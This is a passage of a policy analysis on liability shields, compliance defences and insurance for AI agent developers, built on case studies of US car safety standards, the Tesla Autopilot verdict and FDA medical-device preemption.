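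Whether victims sue also depends on how the harm is spread. If an agent takes $20 from each of a million people, hardly any of them will sue unless a lawyer can combine their claims, but a bank that loses the same $20 million in one transaction almost certainly will. A developer can therefore have a very low q for one kind of accident and a high q for another, and a shield that covers both may raise safety for the first and lower it for the second.

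### Insurance as a source of pressure

Insurance can make a developer care about harm it could never afford to pay for, because a premium replaces a rare, ruinous loss with a yearly bill. Suppose q is 0.15 only because the developer lacks assets. Under ordinary negligence, the developer does nothing, because doing nothing costs an expected $3 million, compared with $3.5 million for following the checklist and $5 million for taking both steps.

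Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy full insurance and the insurer can see which precautions it takes. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses, the premium would be $20 million with no precautions, $10 million with the checklist and nothing with both steps, so the developer would take both. Trout points out that the law has to make such insurance compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have paid.

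If victims rarely win because they can't prove their claims, insurance does little to encourage safety, since the insurer expects to pay out little and charges little. Making compliance a complete defence has a similar effect. The insurer never has to pay for a compliant developer's accidents, so it has no reason to offer a discount for safety measures beyond the checklist.

Insurers also have to notice who is careful. Trout collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. So far, insurers seem to be noticing little about AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk is included, unpriced, in existing cyber and liability policies. In one survey it cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London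 insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another only a fifth of businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

If a company's premium stays the same whether or not it takes a further safety step, insurance probably makes it less careful. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, which leaves the company to cover those losses as far as it can. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base premiums on performance tests and to consider audits against recognised standards. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from such a market.) Under that approach, a developer that follows a checklist could get a lower premium, and the people it harms could still sue.

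### When a shield keeps a useful product on the market

The example assumes that courts never blame a careful developer, but they sometimes do, and careful companies also settle to avoid the risk. Ausness (2008), in *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules*, describes a facility that had no sprinklers when it caught fire. The fire code did not require them in that type of building, and state inspectors had found the facility compliant a few months earlier. Its owner still settled the lawsuits because a trial would have been expensive and uncertain. Ausness uses the case to argue for a strong compliance defence. But if sprinklers would have been worth their cost, the lawsuits encouraged the kind of precaution that such a defence discourages.

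Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make a more general case for shields. They assume that courts make mistakes and that a product is worth more to society than its maker earns from it. Fear of mistaken verdicts can then keep a useful product off the market.

In the AI example, suppose the developer earns $6 million a year before paying for precautions and liability, and the public gains another $10 million that the developer can't charge for. Suppose also that q is 0.6 and that courts sometimes blame careful developers, so a developer that takes both steps still expects to pay $2 million in damages. Including expected damages, its costs are then $7 million with both steps, $8 million with the checklist alone and $12 million with neither. All three exceed its earnings, so it withdraws the agent. With a complete defence, it would spend $2 million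 on the checklist and stay in business. Society would gain $16 million and bear $12 million in costs, leaving it $4 million better off than without the agent.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend a complete defence only if the product does more good than harm even when its maker takes too few precautions. If the public's gain were $5 million instead of $10 million, the agent's benefits would total $11 million, and a complete defence would keep it on sale even though it cost society $12 million. In such cases, they would let victims sue compliant firms but reduce the damages. They suggest that full protection might suit some very beneficial medicines but not cars or aeroplanes.

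The list could also be longer. If the defence required both steps, the developer in the first case would spend $5 million, make a profit of $1 million and leave society $7 million better off. The agent stays on the market because the developer knows in advance what the law requires, and a longer list can provide that certainty too, as long as the developer can afford to follow it.

Uncertainty about the law can also lead a company to pay for precautions that hardly reduce harm but look good in court. Amir and colleagues worry about such excessive caution with new technologies, but the model by Kolstad and colleagues suggests that greater uncertainty can have the opposite effect. When firms have a fairly good idea of what a court will demand, they tend to do a little extra to be safe. When they have almost no idea, they tend to do too little, because a little extra care barely improves their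 chances. The 1987 working paper gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great uncertainty, and AI agents may now be in a similar position. Clearer rules would reduce wasted precautions in the first case and make developers more careful in the second.

### What the example leaves out

The developer in the example cares only about liability and the cost of precautions, but real developers also lose customers after accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Reputational losses lead them to spend on safety even without lawsuits, although the model provider may spend too little because it captures only part of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. For everyday errors, some developers would probably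 take the further step despite a shield.

Lawsuits also produce information. They can force a company to hand over internal documents, and other developers learn from a verdict which precautions a court expects. If a defence ends cases early, less of this information comes out, so the shield does more harm than the example shows.

A checklist can improve over time. If its writers add the further step next year, developers will have to take it to keep their protection. But someone has to try the step first and show that it works. A complete defence gives developers little financial reason to do so, and the checklist's writers may have few new methods to add.

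Developers who write their own checklist may not want to add further steps either. Including the further step would cost each of them $3 million a year, while the $6 million benefit would go to other people.

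## Cars: federal standards, crash tests and the Tesla Autopilot verdict

Car manufacturers face both a compulsory checklist and lawsuits, the combination that came out best in Shavell's model. Since 1968, cars sold in the United States have had to meet federal safety standards, but people injured in cars that meet them can usually still sue. Insurers also run voluntary crash tests and publish the results, which show how manufacturers respond to being graded.

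### A federal minimum that leaves lawsuits in place

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for new vehicles. Most are checklists of performance requirements, such as a limit on how much fuel may leak after a crash. Manufacturers certify their own cars and don't need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA later tests some of the cars, investigates complaints and can order recalls.

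The Act defines each standard as a minimum, but its two main clauses on state law are hard to reconcile. One bars a state from having its own safety standard for the same aspect of performance unless it is identical to the federal one. The other, 49 U.S.C. 30103(e), provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law that includes most negligence and product claims. If a jury's verdict counted as a state standard, the first clause would cancel much of the second.

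### Why a choice of equipment blocked one lawsuit and not another

Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. Honda had complied with federal standard 208, which required manufacturers to fit some but not all of their 1987 cars with passive restraints. These devices, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, work without any action by the occupant.

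Geier argued in her brief, published by the public-interest law group TLPJ, that the clause on common-law liability expressly preserved her claim. In *Geier et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against her. The majority accepted that the clause preserves ordinary lawsuits, but held that it does not protect one that would defeat the purpose of a particular federal standard.

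That purpose was to encourage a mix of restraints. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the regulator had rejected an all-airbag rule partly because it feared a public backlash. In the 1970s, many new cars would not start until the people in front buckled up, and drivers hated this so much that Congress stepped in. A mix of restraints would also show which worked best and give manufacturers time to make airbags safer and cheaper. If juries could have found a car defective for lacking an airbag, every manufacturer would have had to fit one and the mix would have disappeared.

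*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while sitting in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan, wearing a lap belt with no shoulder strap. Two relatives with shoulder straps survived. Standard 208 let manufacturers choose either type of belt for that seat, and Mazda argued that allowing the lawsuit would take that choice away.

All eight justices who heard the case let it go ahead. The regulator had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in inner seats were worth their cost, not because it wanted a mix of belts on the road. Justice Breyer, who had also written the *Geier* opinion, pointed out that many federal standards rest on a judgement about cost, and that if this were enough to block lawsuits, minimum standards would become maximum ones.

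A federal car standard therefore blocks lawsuits like these only if preserving the manufacturer's choice was one of its important aims. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that makers of self-driving systems may use the same argument if a regulator deliberately permits several designs while the technology develops. The NIST framework could not give an AI developer this protection, because it is voluntary.

Federal rules eventually required the missing equipment in both cases. A 1991 statute required airbags, and NHTSA required shoulder belts in inner rear seats by 2007. Some manufacturers had installed both long before they had to.

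### A seat-back standard from the 1960s

When one car hits another from behind, the people in the front car press back into their seats. If a front seat collapses, its occupant can slide backwards or strike a child sitting behind. Federal standard 207, which dates from 1967, requires a seat back to withstand a turning force of 3,300 inch-pounds around the occupant's hips, equivalent to a 165-pound pull 20 inches up the seat. The test applies the force slowly and involves no crash.

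A rough calculation shows how low this requirement is. If a collision speeds a car up by 20 mph in a tenth of a second, the average acceleration is about 9 g, so an upper body weighing 100 pounds presses on the seat with a force of about 900 pounds. Acting a foot above the hips, that force produces a torque of nearly 11,000 inch-pounds, more than three times what the standard requires.

Manufacturers generally build seats much stronger than the minimum. In the late 1990s General Motors introduced seats designed to hold people in place in a rear collision, and Volvo and Saab brought out seats that protect the neck. The threat of lawsuits may have encouraged this work, but customers' interest in safety and the companies' own research may have too.

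There is also a safety argument for seats that bend. A seat that gives way gradually absorbs some of the energy of a crash, while a very stiff one may injure someone who is leaning or sitting awkwardly. NHTSA began considering a tougher standard in 1989 and gave up in 2004, saying the problem was more complicated than making seats stronger and needed more research. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to start again within two years. NHTSA published an advance notice in July 2024, asking for comments on possible changes. It would still have to issue a proposed rule and then a final one to change the standard, and the 3,300 inch-pound requirement is still in force.

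A weak standard matters most in states that give compliance extra weight. Under a 2003 Texas law, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the injury. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.

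The presumption was at issue in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021). In 2016 another vehicle hit the Reavis family's 2002 Lexus from behind in Dallas. The front seats collapsed towards the two young children in the back, who both suffered serious head injuries. Toyota relied on the seats' compliance with federal standards, and the family argued that standard 207 was inadequate. A jury awarded about $242 million. Hurwitz and Lu cite the appeal decision as an example of how claimants can overcome evidence of compliance, either by challenging the standard or by showing that it has little to do with the risk that caused the harm.

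Under a presumption like this, jurors have to judge the regulator's work as well as the manufacturer's. A test that has hardly changed since the 1960s is much easier to attack than a recent, demanding one, so manufacturers have some reason to want the standard improved. They would have less reason if compliance were a complete defence, because a weak standard would then protect them as well as a strong one.

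### Punitive damages for products that complied

Compensatory damages pay for harm, while punitive damages punish the company that caused it. To get punitive damages, claimants usually have to prove that the company did something much worse than being careless, such as consciously ignoring a serious danger. A manufacturer that met every federal standard can argue that it did what the government required and so cannot have been reckless.

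In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the Supreme Court of Tennessee did not treat compliance as decisive. In 2001, a speeding pickup had hit a Dodge minivan from behind. The front passenger's seat gave way, and the passenger's head struck and killed eight-month-old Joshua Flax, who was sitting behind. The seat met standard 207, and Tennessee law, like Texas law, presumed that a product meeting government standards was not unreasonably dangerous. But a former Chrysler manager testified that the company's minivan safety team had judged the seats inadequate years earlier, and that the company had withdrawn the minutes and later disbanded the team.

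The jury awarded $5 million for the baby's death and held DaimlerChrysler and the pickup driver equally responsible. It also awarded $98 million in punitive damages for the death and for the mother's emotional distress. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $20 million, and the state Supreme Court let $13.4 million stand, a little over five times DaimlerChrysler's $2.5 million share of the compensation for the death. The court treated compliance as evidence that the company was not reckless, and the jury could weigh that against evidence that the company knew of the danger.

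Tennessee's legislature changed the rule in 2011. A company can now avoid punitive damages by showing that it substantially complied with regulations that set specific standards for its activity and aim to protect people like the claimant. Under that law, DaimlerChrysler could have argued that its compliance with standard 207 ruled out punitive damages.

*General Motors v. Moseley* (1994) concerned a Georgia teenager who died in a fire after another driver hit the side of his GMC pickup. General Motors had mounted the fuel tanks outside the truck's frame, near its sides. The truck met the federal standard on fuel leaks, which included a side-collision test at 20 mph. Jurors awarded $4.2 million in compensation and $101 million in punitive damages.

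Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because of what the jury had heard about other lawsuits against General Motors. But it held that compliance does not rule out punitive damages when other evidence shows the company behaved badly enough to deserve them. The two sides then settled. General Motors had already moved the tanks inside the frame when it redesigned its pickups for 1988, so the verdict can't have caused that improvement, though earlier lawsuits may have contributed.

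In both cases, what the company knew mattered more than whether it had passed the test. Complying with a federal standard gives a company little protection against punitive damages if its own staff have warned that the standard misses a serious danger, unless a statute like Tennessee's gives compliance more legal weight.

### Building cars to pass the crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, publishes crash-test ratings that manufacturers use in their advertising. In 2012 it introduced the driver-side small overlap test, which simulates a car's front corner hitting a tree or pole. The car runs into a barrier at 40 mph, and only the outer 25% of its width on the driver's side makes contact. These crashes are dangerous because the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs it.

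According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the small overlap test began. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Manufacturers made these changes within about four years, though none had to pass the test.

The institute then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating.

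| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar performance on both sides |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | The structure held up equally well, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more crushing into the cabin than on the driver's side |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more crushing into the cabin |
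| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more crushing, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more crushing into the cabin |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more crushing, and the door opened |

Seven vehicles are a small sample, and some of the difference has innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen the driver's side of any car, and the small gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. Many trips also have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more vehicles quickly.

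Still, another result suggests that manufacturers had designed for the test. In an older IIHS test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, the RAV4 and the CR-V did about as well on the passenger's side as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run this test on the opposite side of the car, so manufacturers had a reason to strengthen both sides of the many models they sell worldwide. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, normally on one side of the car, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen the other side, where the RAV4 was weak.

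The institute began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required it for its highest award starting with 2018 models. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a good rating. These were different vehicles from the seven SUVs, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure improvement directly. But the RAV4 that Toyota redesigned for 2019 earned a good rating on the passenger's side too.

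These were consumer ratings, and a good one didn't protect manufacturers from lawsuits, so the results show how firms respond to a list but not what happens when following it also brings immunity. Manufacturers neglected the passenger's side even though injured passengers could sue them, perhaps because few victims could show that the other side of the same car was stronger. An AI developer might similarly train an agent to refuse the attacks in a well-known test but leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones.

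### Tesla's Autopilot and the levels of automation

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along an unlit country road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

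According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it never sounded an alarm or applied its emergency brakes. It went straight through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

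McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road and settled with the victims separately. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that Tesla shared the blame because Autopilot's design and warnings were defective. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot.

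Tesla wanted to rely on SAE J3016, an engineering society's document that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Autopilot is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs asked the judge to keep J3016 from the jury because Tesla had not used the document's terms in its advertising or public statements.

In the *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let Tesla use the levels. She thought they would help the jury, and noted that both sides' experts, NHTSA and other manufacturers all used them. She saw nothing unfair in jurors hearing terms that Tesla had left out of its advertising. She also allowed evidence of Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall, but only to show that better safeguards had been feasible.

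Tesla used J3016 to argue that McGee was responsible, but couldn't use it to show that Autopilot was safe, because J3016 classifies systems and doesn't test them. The claimants used its term "operational design domain", meaning the conditions a system is designed for, to argue that Tesla should have kept Autopilot within those conditions. Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the system.

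Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it met a relevant government safety standard that it had to meet before going on sale. Following J3016 could not trigger that presumption, because nobody has to follow it to sell a car. In 2019, there was also no federal standard for where drivers could use a system like Autopilot or how it should check that they were paying attention.

Tesla also argued that punitive damages are generally inappropriate when a company's actions are consistent with government standards. It cited *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with all industry and regulatory standards.

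Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages anyway. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond, though it maintained that NHTSA later rejected the recommendation. Bloom also pointed to public statements by Tesla that arguably misrepresented Autopilot's limits. She concluded that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life.

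In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

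Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several business groups support Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the car met or exceeded every applicable industry standard and that this alone should rule out punitive damages. They cite Florida Supreme Court decisions that overturned punitive awards against companies whose products had met performance standards or industry guidelines.

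That argument is stronger when a standard addresses the danger that caused the harm. In *Flax*, the federal standard at least covered seat backs. In the Autopilot case, the claimants mainly complained about safeguards that no federal standard covered, so complying with existing standards was little evidence of whether Tesla had been careful. AI developers may often be in the same position while few standards exist.

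The business groups also argue that the safeguards the claimants wanted were not industry custom in 2019, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a helpful feature without adding several more. They suggest that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all, which is a reasonable concern if such features prevent more crashes than they cause. But General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 whose driver-assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, one company's use of a precaution can help show that others should have taken it too.

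The size of the award is also in dispute. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the victims' full losses of $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's share of those losses counts, which would cap punitive damages at $127.7 million and reduce the total award to about $170 million.

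Florida's attorney general has also asked the court to reverse the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but Electrek reports that it died in committee in March 2026.

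## Medical devices: full protection for some products and none for others

People injured in a car that met every federal standard can usually still sue its manufacturer. For medical devices, the right to sue depends on which of two main routes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to allow the product onto the market. One route makes the manufacturer almost immune to lawsuits over the device's design. The other gives it no such immunity, and some judges won't let jurors hear about the FDA's decision.

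### Two routes to the market

Before 1976, the states supervised new devices largely as they saw fit. Then thousands of women sued over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which put the FDA in charge and sorted devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III.

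Premarket approval is the demanding route, meant for Class III devices. The manufacturer submits all known studies of the device's safety and effectiveness, a full description of how it works and how it is made, and the proposed label. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. It approves a device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness after weighing the probable benefits against the probable risks.

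The other route is 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Congress had let devices from before 1976 stay on the market, and clearance gave newer products a way to compete with them. But the older device may never have passed a safety review. The Eleventh Circuit put the average 510(k) review at 20 hours or less.

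| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is there reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective? | Is this device equivalent to one already on sale? |
| Average review | 1,200 hours | About 20 hours |
| Cost to the manufacturer, 1990s | $111,000 to $828,000 | $50 to $2,000 |
| Devices admitted in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Lawsuits over the design | Mostly barred | Allowed |

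These numbers also show why the FDA doesn't review every device in depth. Spending 1,200 hours on each of the 3,148 devices it cleared in 2005 would have taken almost 3.8 million hours, or about 1,900 people working full time for a year.

### Why Lohr could sue and Riegel could not

The Amendments bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Unlike the car safety statute, they contain no general clause preserving ordinary lawsuits. To decide whether a lawsuit can go ahead, courts therefore ask whether a jury's verdict counts as a state requirement and whether there is a federal requirement for it to conflict with.

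In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suit by Lora Lohr, whose Medtronic pacemaker had failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process, which exempted it from full review because the agency had found it equivalent to an older product. The Court described this process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". Five justices thought that negligence and strict liability claims do impose requirements, but Lohr could still sue because clearance had set no federal requirement for the pacemaker's design.

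Charles Riegel's case involved a balloon catheter, a tube with an inflatable tip that doctors use to open blocked arteries. The FDA gave it premarket approval in 1994. Its label advised against use in heavily calcified arteries and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. In 1996, Riegel's doctor used it in a heavily calcified artery and inflated it to 10 atmospheres. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued its maker, Medtronic, over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

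They lost 8–1. Justice Scalia reasoned that premarket approval does create federal requirements, because the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as its application describes. A New York jury that found the design defective would be requiring a different design. The FDA had examined this catheter for safety and fixed its specifications, but had done neither for Lohr's pacemaker.

### Suing a manufacturer for breaking the federal rule

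After *Riegel*, a patient can sue over an approved device mainly by claiming that the manufacturer broke federal rules, for instance by making the device differently from the design the FDA approved. Lawyers call this a parallel claim because state law then requires nothing beyond what federal law requires. The manufacturer is immune only for the product that the FDA reviewed.

Few patients succeed this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a 2012 report for Congress, describes a review of 75 lower-court decisions after the *Riegel* ruling. The manufacturer won on preemption in 77% of them, including cases where the patient's complaint wasn't detailed enough. In the other 17 cases, the surviving claims alleged a manufacturing defect (the most common), a design change without FDA approval, or a broken promise to the consumer.

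The patient has to describe the violation in detail before the court will order the manufacturer to hand over its records, but often only those records would show what went wrong in the factory. One federal appeals judge complained that this had led to the dismissal of more than 200 potentially valid lawsuits "on a technicality". An AI law that protected compliant developers but let people sue over violations would create the same problem, unless it also gave injured people access to the developer's logs and test results.

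### Why some jurors never heard about 510(k) clearance

Manufacturers of cleared devices have no immunity, but they still want to tell the jury about the clearance. Several judges in the pelvic mesh cases did not let them. Surgeons implant this mesh to support weakened organs or treat incontinence, and tens of thousands of women sued over pain and other injuries. In *Cisson v. C.R. Bard* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to keep the mesh's clearance from the jury, which had awarded $2 million. The court considered clearance weak evidence of safety. It also accepted that arguments over how thorough the FDA's review was would have taken a lot of time and could have confused the jurors.

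Defence lawyers consider this view of clearance out of date. Bexis (2017), on a blog for drug and device defence lawyers, suggests that *Lohr*'s description might at most have been true of clearances in the 1980s. *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr*, an article on the legal database vLex, argues that the case concerned a temporary process in which manufacturers had to notify the FDA but didn't need its permission. Now, a manufacturer whose device works differently from the older device must submit data showing that it is safe and effective.

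That is a good reason not to exclude every clearance automatically. Jurors could learn something from the FDA's decision if the agency examined data on the hazard that injured the patient, but very little if it only compared the device with an older one that nobody had tested for that hazard. Justice Donohue took a similar approach to the scaffold standards in *Sullivan v. Werner*.

### What manufacturers and doctors did after Riegel

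*Riegel* confirmed immunity for approved devices and did not change the law on cleared ones, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. But some courts had already dismissed lawsuits over approved devices, including Riegel's own lawsuit, and the FDA had supported preemption since at least 2004. Some manufacturers may have changed their plans before the decision as a result, which makes the experiment imperfect.

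*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared high-risk and low-risk product categories. Approvals rose more in the high-risk categories after 2008. This is what we would expect if manufacturers care about liability, because immunity is worth more to a manufacturer whose product is more likely to hurt someone.

Gentry and McMichael found that doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. A patient who can't sue the manufacturer may sue the doctor instead, and in a case like Riegel's, where the doctor went against the label, the patient would have grounds to sue. An AI law that shielded developers but not the firms that use their systems could similarly leave those firms facing more of the lawsuits.

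The rise in approvals may mean that the immunity helped patients, by bringing to market useful devices that manufacturers had held back for fear of lawsuits, as in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model. Or it may mean that manufacturers became more willing to sell dangerous devices because they no longer expected to pay for the injuries. The number of approvals is consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require data on injuries per patient treated, before and after the decision.

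### Fewer new devices during lawsuits, but apparently safer ones

A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), comes closer to measuring safety. It followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and covered 37 mass litigation proceedings, in which one federal judge handles many similar lawsuits together. These included about 215,000 individual cases against 16 of the companies. For each company and product category, Galasso and Luo recorded whether the company applied to the FDA to sell a new device each year. They then compared years with and without active litigation, adjusting for the number of injury and malfunction reports and for changes that affected all companies.

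In the categories that attracted lawsuits, a company had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a year without active litigation. During litigation, this chance fell by 15.5 percentage points, or about 40%. The main estimates below come from the 2024 working paper, which Galasso and Luo published in a journal in 2026. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

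| Outcome | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Company being sued applies to sell a new device in that category | −15.5 | −24.5 to −6.5 |
| Other companies apply to sell a new device in that category | −6.1 | −11.0 to −1.2 |
| Share of reports involving death or injury, for devices introduced during litigation | −21.2 | −29.4 to −13.0 |
| The same share, for devices introduced after litigation | −47.3 | −68.3 to −26.3 |
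| Company being sued files at least one safety-related patent in the field | +3.1 | −0.4 to +6.6 |

The first estimate held up in most of the checks. In the strictest check, which compared only very similar products made by the same company, the estimate shrank to 9.6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

The fall in applications was also temporary. Litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after it ended. Galasso and Luo found no fall in related product categories or in patenting. Companies seem to have continued their research and waited to release the results, partly because a patient's lawyer can present a safer redesign as proof that the old design was defective. Shorter proceedings might therefore bring safer devices to market sooner without giving anyone immunity.

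The safety results are encouraging but less certain. Nobody had data on how many patients used each device, so the study couldn't calculate the chance of injury. Instead, it used the share of reports that involved death or injury rather than only a malfunction. This share fell sharply, and the total number of reports fell too, but both could have fallen partly because doctors avoided using products from a troubled category on their sickest patients. The patent data don't depend on usage and also support an improvement in safety, though the increase in patenting was small and disappeared once litigation ended.

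### What the study found about preemption

Galasso and Luo also tested the effect of *Riegel* directly by comparing approved devices with the cleared devices that had the most injury and malfunction reports. After 2008, the chance of active litigation over approved devices fell by 3.1 percentage points relative to the cleared ones (95% interval 0.7 to 5.5). Some of this relative drop may come from more lawsuits over cleared devices rather than fewer over approved ones, since the wave of pelvic mesh cases came after 2008.

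Among approved devices, litigation reduced the chance of a new application by 12 percentage points before *Riegel* and had no measurable effect afterwards. Galasso and Luo suggest that the lawsuits that survived *Riegel* were more often about manufacturing than design and so gave companies less reason to delay a new product. But the later estimate is so imprecise that the effect could have been as large as before.

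They then used the decision to estimate how litigation affects new products in general. They estimated a fall of 141 percentage points, with an interval of about 30 to 252. A probability can't fall by more than 100 points, so the size of this estimate means little. *Riegel* reduced the threat of future lawsuits as well as actual litigation, but the method wrongly attributes the decision's whole effect on new products to the few lawsuits that disappeared.

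Multiplied by the 3.1-point fall in litigation, the estimate implies that the yearly chance of a new application rose by about 4 points for approved devices compared with cleared ones after *Riegel*. This fits Gentry and McMichael's finding that immunity brought more products to market.

If lawsuits make new devices safer, immunity should make approved devices less safe over time. Neither study tested this. Galasso and Luo measured safety after lawsuits began, not after *Riegel* blocked most of them. Based on the two studies, immunity appears to have increased the supply of new devices and probably weakened one source of pressure to make them safer. Its effect on the number of people injured is unknown.

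Galasso and Luo conclude that liability doesn't generally hold back American device innovation. In earlier work, they found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors who feared lawsuits less had less need for safer equipment. They found an exception in permanent implants. After a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants because they earned too little from them to justify the risk, and innovation in those implants dropped substantially. A company that sells cheap access to an AI model could likewise decide that customers who build medical or financial products on it aren't worth the risk.

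### Does a thorough review justify immunity?

Supporters of *Riegel* argue that the FDA is better than a jury at judging a device. It sees the evidence on everyone in the trials and can accept a serious risk for a larger benefit. It once authorised a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because they had failing hearts and few alternatives. Scalia wrote, in a passage quoted by the legal blog Legal Examiner, that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", since the patients who benefited aren't in court.

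This overstates the problem. The manufacturer's experts can tell the jury about those patients, and many courts tell jurors to weigh a design's danger against the cost of making it safer. Jurors sometimes side with the manufacturer even when the plaintiff is badly injured, as they did with Toyota in *Kim*.

A better argument for protection is that a manufacturer generally can't change an approved device in a way that affects its safety until the FDA agrees, so it could be held liable for selling the only version it was allowed to sell. This is only partly true, because the manufacturer can apply to make a change and can sometimes introduce a safety improvement before the FDA has ruled on it.

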